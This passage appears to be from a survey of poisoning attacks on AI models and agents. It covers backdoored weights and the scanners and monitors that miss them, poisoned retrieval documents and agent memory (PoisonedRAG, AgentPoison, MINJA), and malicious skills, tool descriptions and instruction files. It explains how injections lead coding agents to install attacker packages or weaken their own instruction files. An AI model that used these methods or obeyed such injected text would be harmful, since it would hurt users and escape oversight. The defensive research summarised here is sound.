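The backdoored model also passed all seven detectors that Li and colleagues tried. They explain that these tools look for an active backdoor, and this one is still inactive when the buyer receives the model. A buyer should therefore repeat any checks on the finished model, since a clean result for the download is weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

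These experiments used image classifiers, and making an agent produce a whole command is harder than making a classifier choose one wrong label. However, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself triggered a backdoor in a language model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer who can't rely on training to remove a backdoor can try to detect it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner meant to work out the trigger from the model alone, using three common features of backdoored language models.

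Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that created the backdoor. When researchers prompted a model with only the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a chat, it often produced fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes with the trigger included. A trigger also changes how the model processes its input. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Finally, triggers are often inexact, so part of one may be enough to activate the backdoor.

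The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised, then looks for suspicious pieces and tests how strongly each produces these effects. It outputs a ranked list of possible triggers. The user doesn't need to know what the backdoor does, and the scanner doesn't have to train the model.

Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors that the researchers had planted. The company reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms, but its announcement gives no exact rates. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. This makes the search easier, because an approximate trigger can be enough to expose the backdoor.

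The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, as with Hu and colleagues' download command.

Triggers that consist of a subject or a style may also escape it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model will reveal its trigger if it generates enough text without a real prompt. The model's backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The company file paths that worked so well for Hu and colleagues might be hard to recover for the same reason. The trigger for a Lazarus edit could be even harder to recover, because the attacker doesn't train the whole model on poisoned text, so the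 model may not have memorised any.

### Looking for edits in the weights

Zeng and colleagues looked for their own edits in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) emphasises that advanced AI agents can identify these edits, but the detailed results are mixed. The researchers gave two agents 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time, and allowed up to two hours for each. The agents could examine the weights and run the model, but had no original model to compare it with.

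| Auditing agent | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the agent reached no decision or the audit failed. An accusation from either agent was therefore strong evidence of an edit in this test, but the lack of one was weak evidence that the model was safe. GPT-6 Astra never cleared a model, so a buyer who rejected every model it was unsure about would have rejected every clean one. A buyer who accepted the models it was unsure about would have accepted 27% of the edited ones.

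The researchers then built a simpler detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, such as the size of their weights. It caught 32 of the 35 edited models in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

Even the measured rate would cause trouble for a large repository. Suppose that one model in every thousand has such an edit. The detector would probably catch it but would also flag about

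999 × 0.097 ≈ 97 clean models.

In that case, only about one in a hundred flagged models would have been edited, so someone would have to investigate each one by other means. The detector had also been trained on edits made to the same three base models, and with the same method, as the edits in the test. It might do worse against an attacker who designed an edit to avoid these measurements.

Comparing the model's weights with the originals is a stronger check. If a supplier claims to offer an exact copy, any difference is suspicious. Fine-tuning or compression should produce small differences almost everywhere, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. Pogorelec quotes Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison.

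The method requires an original that the buyer can trust. It can't help if an insider altered the model before its first release, or if the backdoor came from poisoned pre-training data. It is also less informative about backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which may spread changes through the model much as legitimate training does. The comparison would show that somebody had trained the model further, but not what it had learned.

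### A monitor that flagged almost everything

Watch the Weights, a defence that Zhong and Raghunathan published in 2025, tries to get around this problem by using the difference in weights to monitor the model while it works. It first calculates

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning has changed the model. It then runs the model on clean examples and records how strongly its internal activity lines up with those directions. If the activity during a later task falls outside the range it recorded, the monitor raises an alarm. A trigger should stand out because it activates a change that normal tasks don't use.

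Boisvert and colleagues tested the monitor on their backdoored base models after clean fine-tuning. It caught every attack in both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks. Its alarms were therefore almost no help in distinguishing attacks from harmless tasks.

The researchers blame the clean examples used to set the monitor's normal range. For customer service, these came from the fine-tuning data, mostly general tool-use examples, and the monitor treated real airline requests as abnormal. For the web, they used 10,000 traces from the same simulated websites as the test, but these still didn't match the test tasks closely enough. The monitor might work better with examples closer to the agent's actual work, but a buyer would have to collect them before deployment, be sure they contained no trigger, and probably replace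 them whenever the agent took on a new kind of task.

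## Poisoned documents and poisoned memory

An agent with clean weights can still act on an attacker's text if it retrieves that text. The attacker only has to write to a source the agent consults, so the attack doesn't have to survive training. The effect can begin as soon as the text is searchable, and removing the text usually ends it.

### The two conditions

A retrieval system turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same with the question, then puts the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's into the prompt.

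In a retrieval system, the model's answer depends on the question and on the *k* documents in the collection that are closest to it. An attacker who adds a document to produce a particular answer must therefore meet two conditions. The document must be among the *k* closest, since otherwise the model's input doesn't change, and it must then cause the model to give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

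Either condition is easy to meet alone. In one test by Zou and colleagues, documents that just repeated the question were always retrieved, but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised solely to force the answer was almost never retrieved, and succeeded 2% of the time. They therefore combined a copy of the question with a short passage stating the false answer as fact. This attack doesn't need hidden instructions, although retrieved text can contain those too.

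### Five slots

Suppose a shop's help-desk agent retrieves the five documents most similar to each question. Someone asks how long customers have to return a laptop, and the five closest genuine documents have similarity scores of 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66. A false document that scores 0.65 has no effect, however persuasive it is, because the agent doesn't retrieve it. If it scores 0.90 instead, it ranks first and displaces the document at 0.66. An attacker with five such documents can displace all the genuine ones, so the real policy never reaches the model.

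Zou and colleagues varied how many of five retrieved texts were poisoned and measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer. The table shows the results for three public question sets.

| Poisoned slots | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

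Here, the model gave the attacker's answer about half the time when only one text was poisoned, although a model that followed the majority would resist one or two. This is probably because the poisoned text answers the question directly, while some of the others only discuss the subject.

The attacker's overall chance of success combines both conditions:

P(success) = Σ P(*j* slots poisoned) × P(success | *j* slots poisoned).

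Suppose each poisoned document independently has a 60% chance of being retrieved. Given the figures for Natural Questions, an attack with one document succeeds 0.6 × 48% ≈ 29% of the time. With two documents, the success rate is about 50%, and with five, about 81%. Adding poisoned documents makes it more likely that at least one is retrieved and that they displace clean ones.

### PoisonedRAG's results

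According to *TRIS* (2026), PoisonedRAG was the first systematic demonstration of this kind of attack on language models. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three question sets, picked a wrong answer for each question, and added five poisoned texts per question to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They assumed the attacker could not see the database, the retrieval system or the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The lowest success rate across eight models was 88%.

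Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest database, but the share matters little, because a poisoned text only has to rank above other texts close to the same question. In a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. When the system was given 1,000 other questions, it retrieved a poisoned text for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

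The attack succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps, working 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets. This kind of agent writes its own search queries, which may not resemble the question the attacker copied.

### Whether the early figures hold

These tests used a plain retrieval system. Real systems have extra steps that can hinder an attack, and many split documents into chunks before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026) found that existing attacks worked only when documents were short enough to avoid this processing.

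Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate document together with the question and keeps the best few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested several attacks with two rerankers, each choosing five documents from 100 candidates. They also designed a new attack that uses confident, encyclopedia-like prose and, if the attacker has a copy of the reranker, changes a few characters to raise the document's score. CorruptRAG, one of the older attacks in the table, was designed in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) to work with a single poisoned text per question, but every attack in these tests used five.

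| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, original | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, more fluent version | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, with access | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

The figures are for Natural Questions and a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The rerankers worked by making the poisoned texts harder to retrieve. PoisonedRAG's texts filled an average of 4.6 of the five slots without a reranker and 1.2 with MiniLM, while the new attack with access filled 4.2. But Yang and colleagues attached the question to every candidate before reranking, which cancelled the advantage poisoned texts gain by copying it. A reranker without this step might protect less.

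Some systems combine embeddings with keyword search. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested an attack on a collection of about 68,000 security forum posts. The attack works only if two documents are retrieved together. Both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attempts with embeddings alone, and in none with the combined search. When the attack also targeted keywords, both were retrieved in 20% to 44% of attempts, though from a sample of only 2,000 posts.

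This defence failed on Wikipedia articles, where both search methods retrieved both documents every time. The documents also turned up for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice. Copying the question into a document also fools keyword search, since the copy contains all the right keywords. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that this copying explained most of the damage to keyword rankings.

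Newer models vary in how well they resist poisoned documents once these are in the prompt. Thornton gave five models the two poisoned documents along with five honest ones, in 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3 produced the attacker's instructions in 7 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. The exact rates are uncertain with so few scenarios, but even 7 out of 15 is far from safe.

Models can also trust a retrieved document too much even when nobody has tampered with it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models by giving them genuine but outdated guidance on questions they had answered correctly without it. One outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Instructing the models to trust the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

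The early figure of about 90% therefore applies to a plain system, but not to every system in use. Ordinary components can cut it by half or more if the attacker hasn't prepared for them, but an attacker who has prepared reverses much of that drop.

### AgentPoison: a trigger that selects the memory

PoisonedRAG targets particular questions, while *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works on any request containing a trigger. It attacks agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks and imitate them. The backdoor is in the stored records, so the attacker doesn't have to train the agent's model.

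The trigger is a short phrase, and the attacker chooses it by how it changes a request's embedding. The search minimises

−(average distance to ordinary requests) + λ × (average distance to other triggered requests),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves triggered requests into an otherwise empty region, and the second keeps them close together there. The attacker's records contain the same trigger, so they are in that region too. A triggered request then retrieves them, while an ordinary request almost never does. Further constraints keep the phrase readable and make the harmful action likely.

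The researchers added 20 poisoned records to a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages and 2 to a health-records agent's 700 experiences. On average, the agents retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2% of triggered cases, and the attack had its final harmful effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the rate of final harmful effects.

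Even 62.6% may be too high, because some of the counted harm may have been ordinary mistakes. When the health-records agent ran on Llama 3 with one type of retriever, it took the attacker's chosen action in 21.5% of cases, yet the harmful effect appeared in 65.6%. That agent got about 62% of its tasks wrong without any attack.

The attacker also needs a way to write to the store, which a shared knowledge base might offer. They then have to get the trigger into a user's request, which is harder because users have no reason to type the phrase.

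### MINJA: false records planted in conversation

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. In their attack, MINJA, an ordinary user plants the false records just by talking to the agent, and the trigger is a term the victim would use anyway, such as a patient's number.

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's prescriptions whenever a doctor asks about patient A. The attacker asks about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, fetches B's data, and saves the exchange in memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the note each time until it is gone. The agent keeps fetching B's data because it retrieves its earlier records and copies their reasoning. The final records contain a normal-looking question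 followed by false reasoning in the agent's own words. When the doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and fetches B's prescriptions instead.

The researchers tested health-records, shopping and question-answering agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

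These results depend on two assumptions that favour the attacker. All users share one memory, and it starts almost empty, with four honest records for the health agent and none for the others. Dong and colleagues tested what happens as honest users add more records. On one set of hospital records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 questions from honest users to 31.1% with 100. On the other set it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for shopping it hardly changed. A hundred questions is very few for a busy service, so these figures are weak evidence about an agent with thousands of users.

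Checking what users type worked as a defence only when the checker was told what to look for. GPT-4o, instructed to flag claims that one person's data was stored under another's, caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on one set of hospital records. With the same instruction, it caught none of the malicious questions sent to the shopping and question-answering agents. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of 135 malicious questions sent to the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the same hospital records.

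### Memory in current assistants

Many assistants store selected facts about the user instead of complete past tasks. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that this selection makes poisoning harder, because a planted record may never be saved. Even if it is saved, it must still be retrievable later. Removing duplicates also helps defend against poisoning. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one attack through malicious web pages needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times.

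Neither obstacle is enough in general to stop an attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested planted memories on the public web versions of several assistants. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the attacker's memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 saved it in 22 of 25. These attempts repeated attacks that had already succeeded in earlier tests, so they show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

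A planted memory affects later behavior mostly when it is relevant to the task. For tasks related to the memory, the complete attack changed what the assistant wrote 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, and what it did 3% to 66% of the time. For unrelated tasks, the figures were at most 1% and 5%, respectively. An attacker therefore does best by planting something that looks like a useful preference or work rule.

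Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover memory poisoning. A developer therefore has to give up some of the convenience of memory for safety. When agents share a memory, a false record can also spread between them.

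### Live web search

An agent that searches the web retrieves from a collection that anyone can add to, and the search engine determines which pages reach the agent. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes *SafeSearch*, an experiment that inserted one unreliable website, written by a language model, into real search results. Across 300 test cases, the attack succeeded against the most vulnerable system up to 90.5% of the time. False claims that were hard to check did the most damage.

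The same survey describes research in which agents that run many searches and compare the results often reduced the effect of a single poisoned page. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add one coordinated result to every search. For these agents, the number of results an attacker can control in each search matters more than the total number of poisoned pages. An attacker may also show the poisoned version of a page only to agents, so a person who follows a report's citation sees a harmless page.

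The attacker doesn't always need their own website either. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that agents' reports on common subjects like investments and medicine repeatedly relied on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In the strongest attack, which poisoned an entire Reddit forum, the agents cited the poisoned content 30% to 53% of the time, even though it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what they retrieved. The attacker didn't have to know the user's question or the agent's searches.

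### The Pravda dispute

The best-known suspected case outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated these stories in 33% of responses.

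A chatbot that had never trained on the network's pages could still find them through web search and repeat them. Many readers took such repetition as evidence of poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has that interpretation in its title, but also quotes NewsGuard on "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots."

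Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that manipulation was the main explanation. They tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, as quoted in an article from UTS (2025), an Australian university. The researchers attributed the references to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages.

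The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams used different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard asked specifically about stories the network had spread, and some of those were probably too obscure for anyone else to have written about. In the five-slot example, an attacker normally has to outrank several honest documents. If only two honest pages exist, three slots are free, and in Zou and colleagues' tests three poisoned slots produced the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. The network may have had this effect without aiming at chatbots, though *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose.

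Data voids also make it hard to tell whether a false answer came from retrieval or training. If few honest pages exist on a subject, both the search results and what the model learned in training will be mostly false, so either could cause errors on the same questions. A citation to a Pravda page shows that retrieval played a part, but not that the model would have answered correctly without it. A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions with web search turned off.

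DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides some evidence for the training route. It found the network's content in Common Crawl and other signs that models had absorbed it, though developers' filters may remove such pages before training. The route affects the remedy because a search provider can remove a site from its results at once, while anything a model has learned stays until its developer changes the weights.

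### Defences and their assumptions

One defence has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) credits this approach to Xiang and colleagues, whose system is RobustRAG. A single poisoned document gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. The method assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the retrieved documents and that enough of the clean ones each contain the full answer. If two of five documents are poisoned and only one of the three clean ones answers the question, the poisoned answer wins by two votes to one.

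Chen and colleagues argue that AgentPoison defeats this defence because it can fill every slot. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with their new attack, which usually fills most of the slots. RobustRAG reduced that attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and increased the time to answer 100 questions from 3.4 to 25.3 minutes. Another defence, TrustRAG, reduced the success rate to 48.0% and took 16.8 minutes.

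Voting is harder to apply to memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that a related defence, which compares the reasoning in different memories, doesn't work when the memories are separate facts. For example, if only one memory records a user's bank, there is nothing to compare it with.

Other defences look for signs of coordination. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes suspicious groups. It is weak when only one poisoned document is retrieved, and it may discard honest documents that happen to agree. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) instead searches for independent evidence and declines to answer if it finds none. In a data void, where no such evidence exists, the best it can do is give no answer, which is still better than a false one.

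All of these defences still depend on the retrieved text, which the attacker may have written. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes this criticism of defences that judge only a document's wording. Allowing only approved sources avoids the problem by judging who wrote the text, but it assumes that those sources are honest, secure and sufficient. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* found that excluding pages written by users blocked its attack but made the reports worse. Ahmed and colleagues showed that approved sources can also go out of date. Their reranker, which considered dates, reduced that problem by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but only when the dates were accurate.

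The equivalent for memory is to record where each entry came from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists provenance controls and access permissions among the defences for stored knowledge. With that record, an agent could use one person's entries only in that person's sessions, give less weight to entries from web pages, and delete every entry from a source that turned out to be malicious. Keeping each user's memory separate would stop the simplest form of MINJA, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over the victim's account.

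This approach assumes that the recorded origin is correct and stays attached to the entry. If an agent summarises a web page and saves the result as the user's preference, the entry no longer shows that its content came from the web. The program around the agent should therefore record the origin instead of asking the model to supply it. An entry can be false even if its origin is recorded correctly, and there is still little evidence on how well such records protect working agents.

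## Poisoned prompts, tool descriptions and skills

Skills and tool descriptions are supposed to give an agent instructions, unlike retrieved documents, which are supposed to give it information. An attacker who writes a skill therefore doesn't have to trick the agent into mistaking data for a command. The agent has to follow some of the text it receives, but the model can't reliably identify which text it should follow.

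### One stream of text

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as one long sequence of tokens. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) points out that models have no built-in understanding of speaker roles. A small program called the chat template joins the messages and adds special tokens that mark where each one begins and who sent it. The model learns in training to respect these labels, but nothing enforces them.

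A language model has no separate input for data, so the files an agent opens enter the same sequence as the user's request. A database can receive a command and the user's data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command.

An agent can't simply ignore all instructions in files, because users often want it to follow them. A README, the file that introduces a project, may explain how to build the program, and a bug report may give the command that reproduces an error. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the agent can't reliably tell either from the tokens it reads.

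Developers can label text that comes from outside sources. In spotlighting, for example, the program puts markers around such text and instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. Labels can help, but they are also text, so the model may ignore them and an attacker may imitate them. *ChatInject* (2025), cited by Fogel and colleagues, found that injections imitating role markers worked more often than the same content without them.

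### Injections that an agent meets once

In every session, installed poisoned instructions are either in the agent's prompt from the start or loaded whenever a task needs them, and the agent is supposed to follow them. By contrast, an injection in a web page affects only agents that open the page, has to compete with the user's request, and normally loses its influence when the session ends.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how well injections work on coding agents that read issues. Issues are bug reports or requests filed on a software project, and developers often ask agents to fix them. It tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with three models: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Of the malicious issues, 66.5% got past every safeguard.

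Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), an article for Codex users, describes how the researchers turned six issues for two real projects into 696 variants. They ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, for 4,176 runs.

| What the injected text asked for | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Installing the attacker's software package | 96.6% |
| Weakening the agent's own instruction file | 84.7% |
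| Planting a script that runs again later | 59.8% |
| Overloading the computer | 24.9% |

Agents often install packages while fixing a bug, which probably explains why the first attack almost always worked. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time with GPT-5.3 Codex but 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6. In all 1,400 blocked runs, the model either refused or judged the source untrustworthy. The agent programs' safeguards blocked none of the attacks, and spotlighting didn't prevent them in any set-up where the researchers tried it.

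The large number of runs makes these results look more precise than they are. The success rate was exactly 72.2% whether the text arrived in the issue, a comment, a PDF, a website or source code, and changing the text's language or capitalisation made no difference. Most of the variants therefore repeat the same few tests, and the percentages mainly describe six issues. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

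The second row of the table shows how an injection can become a permanent instruction. Once an agent has copied the attacker's text into its own instruction file, it will read that text in later sessions, even if nobody opens the issue again. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark for this process. It records when the agent saves untrusted text as an instruction and any harmful action that follows, so a tester can see whether a defence stopped the agent from saving the text or only from acting on it.

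### Shared prompts and repository instruction files

Shared prompt templates are instructions with gaps for the details of a task. Someone who pastes one into an agent gives its text the same authority as their own request. An attacker could add a sentence that makes the agent favour one supplier, or behave differently whenever a request mentions payments. Fogel and colleagues cite work by Guo and Cai (2025) in which changes to a system prompt alone had a lasting effect on a model's behaviour. The attacker in that work controlled the system running the model, but a company that adopts a stranger's template gives the stranger some of the same influence. Most templates are fairly easy to check because they are short enough to read in full.

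Repository instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, come with a project's code. When a developer downloads the project and starts an agent in its folder, the agent loads the file, which the developer often hasn't opened. Anyone who can get a change accepted into the project can therefore give instructions to other people's agents.

A project's settings files can be even more powerful. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* that Google's Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without a person present, as it does in automated build systems. A settings file in the project could then approve commands in advance. This could be very useful to an attacker because build systems often hold passwords and keys for releasing software. Google confirmed the vulnerability.

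An instruction file can also come from outside a project. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described malware the company had found on a customer's computer. A website had placed an instruction file in the Downloads folder, where a coding agent working there would read and follow it. Fadilpašić (2026) also covered the case in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The evidence comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and one infected machine doesn't show how common they are.

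Several groups have built tests of how agents handle poisoned repositories. *Trojan Horse* (2026) hides a payload in complete copies of real projects and gives the agent ordinary development tasks that don't mention the payload. *RepoGuardBench* and the UK Government's *CodeIPI* also measure whether the agent fixes the bug it was given. Without that measure, a useless agent that ignored everything in the repository would get a perfect security score.

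### Tool descriptions

An agent reads the descriptions of its tools before it decides which to use, so a malicious description can affect a session even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, an attacker could write in the description of a currency converter that the agent must read a private file before using any other tool. The user would probably never see this text, because most programs show only the tool's name.

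A description can also do harm just by making a tool sound useful. *ToolTweak* (2025), cited by Qu and colleagues, showed that attackers can influence an agent's choice between tools this way. An experiment by Fogel and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. They gave agents legitimate tools and one attacker's tool with a plausible description. An agent based on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, chose the attacker's tool in 17.2% of cases, even though nothing else in its prompt favoured it.

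The supplier of a Model Context Protocol server can also change a tool description after the user has approved it, so a company that reads every description when it connects a server can't be sure its agents will read the same text a week later. The agent program could store the approved text and ask the user for approval again if it changes.

### Harmful examples in skills

An agent follows a skill with the user's permissions. Qu and colleagues tested skills that never tell the agent to do anything harmful but hide a harmful step in their documentation, in sample code or a settings template. An agent that treats the sample as the recommended method copies it into its work and runs it. In one example, a function for reading PDF files also sends the computer's stored passwords to an outside server.

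The researchers wrote 81 such skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce variations, for a total of 1,070. They assumed the user had already installed each skill, then gave the agent a routine request to process a file with it. A second model, Sonnet 4.6, classified the results, and two security experts checked a tenth of them. The table shows the share of skills with each result.

| Agent program | Model | Agent wrote the harmful code but didn't run it | Agent ran it | Test ended in an error |
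| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

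Qu and colleagues' headline "bypass rate" of 11.6% to 33.5% counts both the cases where the agent ran the harmful code and those where it only wrote it. Code that the agent only wrote could still do harm if the user ran it later, but the user would have a chance to notice it first. The errors lower some figures. Among the tests that OpenHands completed with MiniMax-M2.5, the agent ran the harmful code 72% of the time. Codex ran it in about 10% of the tests it completed.

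The 2.3% rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 means that 25 of the 1,070 skills worked, not that each skill worked on 2.3% of attempts. The researchers repeated successful tests at least three times and kept only results that a majority of the repeats confirmed. An attacker could run the same tests in private and publish one of the skills that worked, so even this low rate is only limited reassurance.

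Most of those 25 skills changed settings instead of openly stealing something. The only one that all three models ran in Claude Code was a nine-line script that added the attacker's server to the computer's list of sources for software packages. Nothing harmful happens until the user installs a package, perhaps weeks later. The models described the change as routine setup, which is how it looks to anyone who doesn't know who owns the server.

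Qu and colleagues argue that the agent program's own safeguards add little when the model is well trained to refuse. Sonnet 4.6 refused only five skills in Claude Code that it ran in OpenHands, which has fewer safeguards, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. However, the total number of skills that Sonnet ran rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. Most of the increase must have come from skills whose code Sonnet wrote but didn't run in Claude Code. The program therefore seems to matter for Sonnet too, mainly at the point where harmful code would run. The two programs differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which safeguard was responsible.

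For comparison, the researchers also put openly malicious commands in the skills. None of these worked with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. This seems to conflict with the 41.1% that Singh and colleagues measured for the same model. The most likely explanation is that Singh and colleagues put their injected text in an issue the agent had been asked to fix, so installing a package looked like part of the job. In both studies, attacks seem to have worked best when the harmful step resembled normal work. Whether the injected text was a command or an example may matter less.

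Existing scanners caught 90.7% of the poisoned skills. Of the 99 they missed, 27 also got past the models. In Claude Code, between 13% and 21% of the skills got past each model alone, but only 17 (1.6%) got past all three. Requiring several different models to approve a skill might therefore help, although the researchers didn't measure how many harmless skills this would block.

They reported four vulnerabilities to the makers of the agent programs, who confirmed all of them and fixed two. The OpenHands fix added a warning to the system prompt that repository content is untrusted. In a retest, OpenHands refused all three attacks that had previously succeeded. Three cases are too few to show that such a warning works in general, especially since spotlighting failed in Singh and colleagues' tests.

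### How many skills are malicious

Users get most skills from public marketplaces, many of which do little or no checking. In February 2026, a researcher at the security company Koi reported an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The researcher found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign (Tech Newsday, *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace*, 2026).

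Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* gives second-hand figures from a larger scan. Between March and May 2026, the number of malicious skills found grew from about 600 to more than 3,000, but the number scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. The rise in the raw count is weak evidence that a typical skill has become more dangerous, and the counts depend on what the scanner classifies as malicious.

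Neither figure measures how many people installed the skills. A marketplace with few malicious skills can still be dangerous if one of them becomes popular.

### When the linked page changes after review

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that a skill can pass review without containing anything harmful. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the file and its GitHub history, and distinguishes what Hoppe could check from what AIR reported about itself.

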